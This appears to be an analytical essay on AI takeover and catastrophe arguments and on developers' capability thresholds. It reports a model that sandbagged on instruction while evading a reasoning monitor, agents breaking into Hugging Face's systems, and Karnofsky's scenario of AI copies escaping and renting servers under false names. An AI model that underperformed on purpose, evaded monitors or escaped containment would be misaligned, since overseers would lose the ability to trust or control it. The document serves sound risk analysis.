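The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest attack on the first premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and says in a note that Chalmers's version may not need it. But his doubts about growth apply equally to G.

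He first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually slows. For example, a 1960 model fitted to a period of very fast population growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Ideas also become harder to find, and AI researchers would face the same problem. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. From 1971 to 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell by a factor of 18, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because the industry spent far more on research.

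Bottlenecks and physical limits could slow growth too. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. Factories and power stations take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad's fifth reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance on tasks including chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Whether growth looks linear depends partly on the units. Chess and Go ratings are scaled so that every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks advocates to specify a measure that grows quickly and also matters for designing AI.

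Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers wrote that the relatively small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design capacity, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Talking only about design capacity doesn't solve the problem, because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. The doubt about Turing's machines counts directly against the version with G, which needs each designer to produce a better designer.

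Bostrom's growth model has a similar weakness. It calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving AI by "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of improvement requires. To get explosive growth, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean recalcitrance falls as the system improves. He compares this rate to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistor numbers, combined with advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, as the eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows.

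One reply is that although ideas get harder to find, AI should supply many more researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reports that economic growth models often predict explosive growth by default if AI can substitute for human labour on most or all tasks. In such models, output can pay for more AI workers, who raise output again. This is a serious answer to Thorstad, but it assumes AI that can do most or all tasks, so it gives much less support to someone who starts from a system that is good at AI research and poor at other things.

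A better reply is that an uneven system can become dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". In the invented example, one successor was enough to enter the danger set for takeover. His case is strong against the prediction that a machine will be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, but much weaker against the prediction that a system will repair a few weaknesses.

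Thorstad anticipates arguments that don't assume an intelligence explosion and says their proponents have more to prove. Slower growth gives people and competing AI projects more time to respond, and a less powerful system may be unable to cause an existential catastrophe. Both points apply to a short chain of improvements, so anyone who relies on one has to specify which ability is missing, how much of it the system needs, and why nobody would notice it developing.

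### AI systems doing AI research

AI companies now publish some evidence on how much their systems contribute to AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of this work AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, meaning they completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records.

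These figures measure who does the work, whereas G′ measures how good a system the work can produce. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. If nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Anthropic has already met such a limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

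AI systems have so far been better at carrying out research than at producing new results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI models try to reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But when AI agents attempted original research in Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they did the engineering, and the research's original authors rejected the resulting papers.

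The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, tested six of them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The AI models started from the record of March 2026, had a budget of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements, but a self-amplifying system would soon run out of easy improvements too.

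Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration. Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Past gains in efficiency can make new ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which can help find new ones. The model expresses the strength of each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any more researchers or computing power if

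a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, the total, a + bc, is 0.8, so progress continues but its percentage rate falls. If AI became more useful to researchers and b rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. A total of 1 gives steady growth, as in the first row of the earlier table. If each generation takes the same time, the second row corresponds to a total of 0.5.

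This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. AI systems could do all AI research without accelerating it if new ideas became hard enough to find.

Cunningham and colleagues' tentative estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for AI models based on many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be strengthening. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that shortages of data, computing power or experiments could bring an acceleration to an end. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and can't rule out an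 extended, rapid acceleration.

Newer evidence suggests that progress inside Anthropic has sped up. The company had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, describes an analysis METR published in November 2026, based on about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. It ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's earlier finding, because METR's estimate includes acceleration from every cause. It also doesn't show that the acceleration would continue if staff and computing power stopped growing.

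ETV Bharat (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. By his account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default. Chalmers's motivational defeaters are also relevant, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down.

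METR's doubling may apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction between narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, and the broader ones that affect the economy. An AI system could improve quickly at narrow capabilities and slowly at broad ones. In Chalmers's terms, G would rise without much change in H. Long-term planning and political strategy are especially hard to grade because their results may take years to appear. Current measurements could therefore show rapid progress in AI research but provide little evidence about whether these abilities are improving too.

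## The practice of setting a danger threshold for each capability

Leading AI developers test a model separately in a few areas, such as biology and hacking, and apply stronger safeguards once it reaches a set level in any of them, called a capability threshold. A model can cross a threshold while remaining much worse than people at most other things, so developers may treat it as dangerous before it surpasses people overall.

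### From profiles to thresholds

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave an early account of this approach. It recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its "capability profile" would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses the model or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. In the terms used here, such a model is in the danger set. The paper counted tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as extreme harm.

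The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities a model might have: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. It leaves out generally useful abilities such as understanding text. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to spread copies of themselves, and Google DeepMind was testing manipulation with a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

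Shevlane and colleagues thought the riskiest scenarios would combine several of these capabilities, and called for research into which combinations are most dangerous. The company frameworks that followed mostly set a separate threshold for each capability. Separate thresholds are easier to test, but they can miss dangerous combinations.

### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a threat scenario. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm in the scenario is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way without advanced AI, and either immediate or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In one such scenario, terrorists without expert training use a model to make a known pathogen.

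The next step is to specify the capability this scenario requires. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known threats. Novices are people with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI can't ask novices to build a biological weapon, so it needs tests that stand in for the real task. It suspects that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind learned by doing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test therefore has 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. A score of 31% suggests that a model may have reached the threshold. That is the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile, based on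 the scores of 36 virologists.

Developers also need a safety margin because a test can understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind has described early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level. Suppose a harm requires a biology score of 8, models may gain one point before the next test, and better tools could add another half point. The test should then raise an alert at 6.5.

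The last step is to require safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs them before release, and a model at Critical, the higher threshold, also needs them during development. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified safeguards adequate for Critical, it is supposed to halt further development. A group of company leaders reviews the test results and other evidence and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject.

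The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard very vague because it doesn't specify how much assurance is enough. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remains more protective than the competitor.

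The basic rule is simple. If cᵢ is a model's level on capability i and tᵢ is the threshold for that capability, the developer must act if

cᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one i.

Setting a separate danger threshold for each capability requires no weights or common unit. It also keeps a weakness in one area from canceling a strength in another, as can happen in an average.

### How the companies define their levels

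OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, High means a capability that could "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical means a capability that could well create a "qualitatively new threat vector", a way of causing severe harm with no close precedent.

Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table paraphrases the levels for biology and related weapons.

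| Level | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A person with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert | Develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | A person with a basic technical background | Make known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A group with expert knowledge | Make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
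| Google DeepMind, first CBRN level | A person or group with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biology if, with the right equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

These definitions refer to people only within one domain, and mostly as recipients of help. They compare a person who has the model with a similar person who doesn't. Suppose a novice's chance of making a pathogen is 1% without a model and 5% with it. The model has raised the chance fivefold, even if it knows less than a professional virologist. Another model might outscore every virologist and still not raise a novice's chance, because novices can't follow its instructions.

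OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity measures a model against the target's defences, as any danger set does, and doesn't mention human skill. A model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal.

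Developers still have to choose which capabilities to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle the risks of persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the same year. A model that was exceptionally good at manipulating people could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

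### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra is an example of this procedure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls before making a final decision and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model. OpenAI released it two days later with additional safeguards.

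OpenAI rates models in three categories, and it put Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Averaging these levels would not help anyone decide what to do, because the cybersecurity level requires the strictest safeguards whatever the other two levels are.

Anthropic treats its model Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. So in biology, both companies treat their models as past the threshold for helping novices with known weapons, but not the threshold for helping experts with new weapons. Each company writes its own definitions and chooses its own tests, so this doesn't show that the models are equally dangerous.

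Later releases have also crossed OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported in late October that the company had released another such model at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was in progress, but in October Help Net Security was still using the April 2025 definition.

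### Weights inside a domain

Separate thresholds remove the need to weigh biology against hacking, but biology itself involves several skills. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra had reached the High threshold. Because the company trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, it also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Mark that suggests High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
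|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on and specialist knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. If the rule had required passing every test, Astra would not have reached High. Without the adjustment for refusals, it would have passed only two. OpenAI is considering retiring the last two tests because they may have become too easy to be informative. Astra passed only one of the other two.

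The Critical level for biology raises the same problem, with less evidence to settle it. OpenAI used four prediction tasks, such as predicting how a small change to a human protein affects its function. Astra didn't reach the mark on any of them. On the protein task, the better of two versions of the model scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. For three of the tasks, OpenAI acknowledged that setting a mark was difficult and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If those experts had been more or less cautious, the marks might have been quite different.

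Scoring a domain therefore involves some of the same arbitrary choices as scoring intelligence. Developers have a better way to settle them, because they can estimate the weights inside a domain against the harm in question, whereas no experiment can show how much chess should count towards general intelligence. The weights are still hard to estimate, but researchers can give a model to novices, let them attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, and see which test scores predict success. OpenAI accepts that such studies may eventually change its conclusion about Astra.

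### The EU's single number

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a single number at one stage. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that number as posing systemic risk.

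The amount of computing used in training ranks all models on one scale, but it measures what went into them rather than what they can do. Two models trained with the same amount could have very different abilities if one learned mostly from computer code and the other from biology papers. A small model trained only to design proteins could be more useful for making a pathogen than a chatbot that took a thousand times as much computing to train. More efficient training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually corresponds to greater ability.

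The presumption is more useful as a filter for choosing which models to examine closely. A regulator can check the amount of computing before training ends, when there is no finished model to test, and can then require the developer to examine particular risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the EU's code of practice for these models names four: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes systemic risks domain by domain. The close examination therefore still considers capabilities separately.

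### What a crossed threshold shows

A crossed threshold is evidence that a model could contribute to severe harm if its safeguards failed, not a prediction that it will. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats a dangerous capability as a hazard, safety engineers' term for a potential source of harm. For example, a model's ability to help with biological weapons is a hazard, but someone would still have to release a pathogen before anyone died.

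Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone attempts an attack with a model, a 10% chance that they get past its safeguards, and a 2% chance that the attack then succeeds. The total risk is 0.02%. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 20%, the total risk rises tenfold to 0.2%. Safeguards that attackers get past only 1% of the time would bring it back to 0.02%. The threshold is the level of capability at which the old safeguards are no longer good enough.

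A model that can cause severe harm may still be far from able to take over. Severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, can be far smaller than Sotala's catastrophe of ten million deaths, and a takeover also requires lasting control. A Critical rating in cybersecurity is relevant to takeover because a model that can break into well-protected systems may also be able to escape the ones that contain it, though it would need to do more than escape to gain control. OpenAI warns that strong hacking combined with the ability to act alone for long periods could compromise its means of tracking every other risk.

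Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that loss of control depends not only on an AI system's capabilities but also on where people use it, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do. A system that is very good at hacking can do little damage until somebody connects it to a network. Stix and colleagues focus on these other factors because researchers don't yet understand well enough how capabilities contribute to loss of control, and they deliberately leave capability thresholds aside.

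A low score on a difficult test of dangerous knowledge is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that passes usually has the knowledge, unless it had seen the answers before, but one that fails may still have it, because the testers might not have found the right way to ask. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers.

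A model might also fail on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment gave no sign that Astra would underperform deliberately without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if it occurred.

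Models can also do damage without reaching the highest level. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved. So models without that rating carried out the attack, and the safeguards around them failed to prevent it.

### Danger below every threshold

The most serious weakness of separate thresholds is that a model could stay below all of them and still be in the danger set. The earlier takeover example requires at least 8 in hacking and persuasion, 7 in planning and 5 in physical action. Suppose a developer sets thresholds of 9 for hacking, biology and AI research. A model with 8 in those three abilities and in persuasion, 7 in planning and 5 in physical action crosses none of them, but it meets every condition for a takeover.

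A defender of thresholds can reply that the developer doesn't have to monitor every combination of abilities, because lowering the hacking threshold from 9 to 8 would catch this model and every other model able to carry out this takeover. More generally, if a harm requires a minimum level in each of several abilities, monitoring one of them is enough if its threshold is no higher than the minimum for that ability. But this causes false alarms, because the developer would also have to apply safeguards to a model with 8 in hacking and 1 in planning, which couldn't carry out a takeover.

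This solution works less well if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, since there may then be no fixed minimum. Suppose an attack has three steps, each depending on a different ability, and the developer acts if a model's chance of success at any step reaches 80%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a network | 90% | 70% |
| Deceiving an employee | 10% | 70% |
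| Avoiding detection | 10% | 70% |
| Whole attack | 0.9% | 34.3% |
| Crosses a threshold | Yes | No |

If the steps are independent, Model B is about 38 times as likely to succeed as Model A, but only Model A triggers safeguards. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 10% for every model that passes, the developer would have to lower all three thresholds to about 46%. Even that wouldn't be enough if a human accomplice could reliably deceive the employee and avoid detection, because a model with a 40% chance of breaking in would then give the whole attack a 40% chance of success.

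The same problem arises when several AI systems are used together. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can supply some of the capabilities a model lacks. An attacker could use one company's model for hacking and another's for persuasion, even if both models are below their thresholds. Neither company would see the combination in its own tests.

Some abilities matter mainly because they strengthen other abilities. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that deception amplifies other dangerous abilities. A deception threshold based only on the harm that lies cause would miss this effect. Moderate skill at lying might not do much harm by itself, but it could help an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

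Developers can reply that their domains are broader than the single abilities in these examples. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes devising and executing a whole attack from a high-level goal, which requires planning as well as technical skill. Model B would score 34% on a test of the complete task, rather than 70% on each of three separate tests, and a developer could set the threshold accordingly. Defining a domain to include several skills makes it harder to score but helps developers account for combinations of those skills.

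OpenAI also has some rules for combinations of capabilities across domains. If a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, the company requires a report on safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. It also studies long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance and the ability to undermine safeguards, but has set no thresholds for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Reviewers ask whether all the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. OpenAI says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

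A review of this kind can consider a model's whole profile, which separate thresholds can't, but it relies more on judgement and is harder for outsiders to check. It also has to look for dangers that none of the thresholds cover. Suppose a model scored 10 in persuasion and planning and 3 in everything else. The model might help someone gain control of a government without crossing any of OpenAI's thresholds, because the company's tracked categories include neither ability on its own.

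## Arguments that need no AI to be better than humans

Developers set capability thresholds to catch a model that is unusually good at something dangerous, but AI might also cause a catastrophe without outperforming anyone. This could happen because there are so many systems, because society comes to depend on them, because their smaller harms add up, or because people supply the abilities they lack. None of these arguments requires AI systems to be better than humans overall, though most of their proponents still compare the two in some narrower way.

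### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside whether AI systems would want to do this.

His estimate relies on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it. He adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and imagines a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

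10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 317 million years. That is enough for 317 million copies to work for a year each, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population.

How many copies can run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies at once. If it took three months, it must have used four times as many computers, which could run about 1.3 billion copies. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, the one-year figure would fall to about 3 million. He expects the population to grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently.

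Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would first look for somewhere safe to run, because people could respond by switching off the servers. The systems could pay or threaten people to rent property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. Limiting the number of copies might not help, because one escaped system could make money, rent computers and run more copies of itself.

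"Human-level" is itself a ranking, however. Karnofsky's system matches people at roughly every intellectual task, and an AI system with an uneven profile may never do that. His argument works better if the systems only have to be good enough at each task their plan needs, and numerous enough to carry it out:

cᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every task i in the plan, and n ≥ N.

Here cᵢ is the system's level at task i, mᵢ is the minimum the task requires, n is the number of copies and N is the number the plan requires. For example, someone renting a server under a false name has to satisfy the company that owns it, regardless of how well the world's best fraudster would do. This condition defines a danger set with one more entry in the profile, for the number of copies.

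The restated premise doesn't require AI systems to be better than humans, but it does require them to be competent at a range of tasks. The plans Karnofsky describes involve recruiting allies, hiding, making money, and building weapons or taking control of existing ones. Some of these can replace others, but a system that is very bad at planning might fail at all of them.

Having many copies also helps less if they share weaknesses. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of finding a way into a military network. If their chances are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 copies gets in. But copies of one system learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. If there is a 40% chance that the system can't recognize the network's flaw, even 300 million copies can't raise the chance of success above 60%. Shared weaknesses also help defenders, because a trick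 that fools one copy will often fool the rest.

This objection is strong for tasks that require insight but weak for tasks that mainly require labour, such as making a million phone calls. An alliance of systems from different developers would share fewer weaknesses, but its members' cooperation would be harder to assume. Karnofsky stipulates that they cooperate. Copies of one system can at least work together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

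### Effects that nobody can stop

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines a dangerous AI technology by its effects instead of its intelligence. It calls an AI technology "prepotent" if it meets two conditions. Deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

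They avoid the word "superintelligence" because an AI system could be a serious threat without every ability in Bostrom's definition. They write that AI doesn't have to be human-level, general or superintelligent to become a source of existential risk. But they call it only "conceivable" that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning.

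One of Critch and Krueger's examples is replication speed. A virus can kill a much larger organism by using the organism's cells to copy itself. It isn't more intelligent than its host in any natural sense and only has to get past the immune system. An AI system that multiplied and consumed resources too quickly for people to intervene would be prepotent in the same way. Another example is skill at manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger compare this with one man's influence over others before the Holocaust, so their argument doesn't seem to require superhuman persuasion.

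Their remaining example does rank AI against humans. A "technologically autonomous" system outperforms the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. It only has to be better in one broad field, but it has to beat a much stronger group than the best individual humans in Carlsmith's condition.

The definition of prepotence doesn't require comparing minds, but that makes it hard to apply in advance. Showing that a system is prepotent requires first showing that humanity couldn't stop it, which is what a risk argument is supposed to establish. The virus comparison is also incomplete. A virus gets everything it needs from its host, whereas software that has filled the existing computers needs more chips, and people run the factories that make them.

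Prepotence covers both takeover and other catastrophes. A prepotent system could take control of the world in pursuit of its own goals, but it could also destroy humanity without taking control, by multiplying until it had used up what people need to live.

Under the condition about agreement, a technology isn't prepotent if people could stop it by acting together but never manage to. Critch and Krueger recognize that humanity could go extinct this way, despite having a chance to prevent it at every point, but they don't focus on this case.

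### Replacing people one role at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government that depends on taxes from its workers has a reason to educate and listen to them. A dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they have less need to answer to them.

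If AI systems did most of the work, governments could collect most of their taxes from AI profits and use machines as police and soldiers. People might still vote, but refusing to work, pay taxes or fight would no longer give them much influence.

An employer can have reason to replace a person with an AI system that does the job worse. Suppose a firm pays a translator $40 a page, while an AI system that translates less well costs $1 a page and correcting its mistakes costs another $9. The firm saves $30 a page by switching to the AI system. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI widely for stories, songs and pictures because it is cheap and can tailor the result to each user, even though it can't always match the best human work.

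The argument therefore requires only that, for each role, some AI system does the job acceptably at a lower cost than a human, including the cost of its mistakes. Unlike Good's ultraintelligent machine, these systems don't have to be good at anything outside their roles.

Kulveit and colleagues sometimes claim more than their argument needs, such as that AI may become a "superior substitute for human cognition" across a broad range of activities. Without that claim, their argument still requires ranking AI systems against people, but only by cost and only within one role. Employers make this comparison whenever they decide whom to hire, using money as a common unit.

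A cost advantage is also easier to lose than an advantage in ability. In the example, the translator could win the work back by charging less than $10 a page, but might not earn a living wage or have much bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies might outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities unaffordable while the economy grows. The argument requires the cost advantage to extend to nearly all the roles that give people influence, since a small group of irreplaceable workers could still threaten to strike.

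Institutions might also adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. They describe society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas he expects people to organize, form coalitions and fight over how to use the technology. But he also thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI.

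Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but doubt it would last. Companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence governments and public opinion. A state that supports its unemployed citizens gains power over them just as it stops depending on their taxes. A country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't. For these reasons, they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, though they think people can still intervene now.

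The disagreement is largely about timing. People who do most of the work can stop an economy by striking, so resistance is most powerful early on. But at that stage the economy may be growing and most people getting richer, which makes the danger easy to miss. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but he doesn't show that opposition would arrive while people still had enough influence for it to work.

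If AI systems end up making the decisions and people can't win that power back, the result is a takeover, even though no system planned it. If the power passes to the owners of a few companies, most people lose control but a few humans keep it, which would be a different kind of catastrophe.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system killing everyone. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a further event causes irreversible collapse.

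Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can hack household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

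The harms come from many systems, and none of them has to be more capable than people overall. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* accordingly lists the competency required for gradual loss of control as "variable". But the attack that sets off the collapse, a blackout across three continents, might require exceptional hacking, and the scenario would then depend partly on a decisive ability. The argument relies least on such an ability when the final event is one that a healthy society would have survived.

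A simple model with invented numbers shows how gradual damage from AI could leave society vulnerable to a shock. Suppose AI does 3 points of damage to society each year, people repair 2, and society collapses if the total reaches 20. At first, a sudden shock of 8 points would do no lasting harm. After twelve years, 12 points of damage have accumulated, and the same shock would cause collapse. If people notice the problem after six years and begin repairing 4 points a year, they remove all the accumulated damage in another six years.

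So the argument holds only if harm outpaces repair for a long time, and slow harms give people time to notice them. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of agencies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, which assumes the harms can be detected. But people may notice a problem and still not fix it. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, which scientists have measured for decades while emissions continued.

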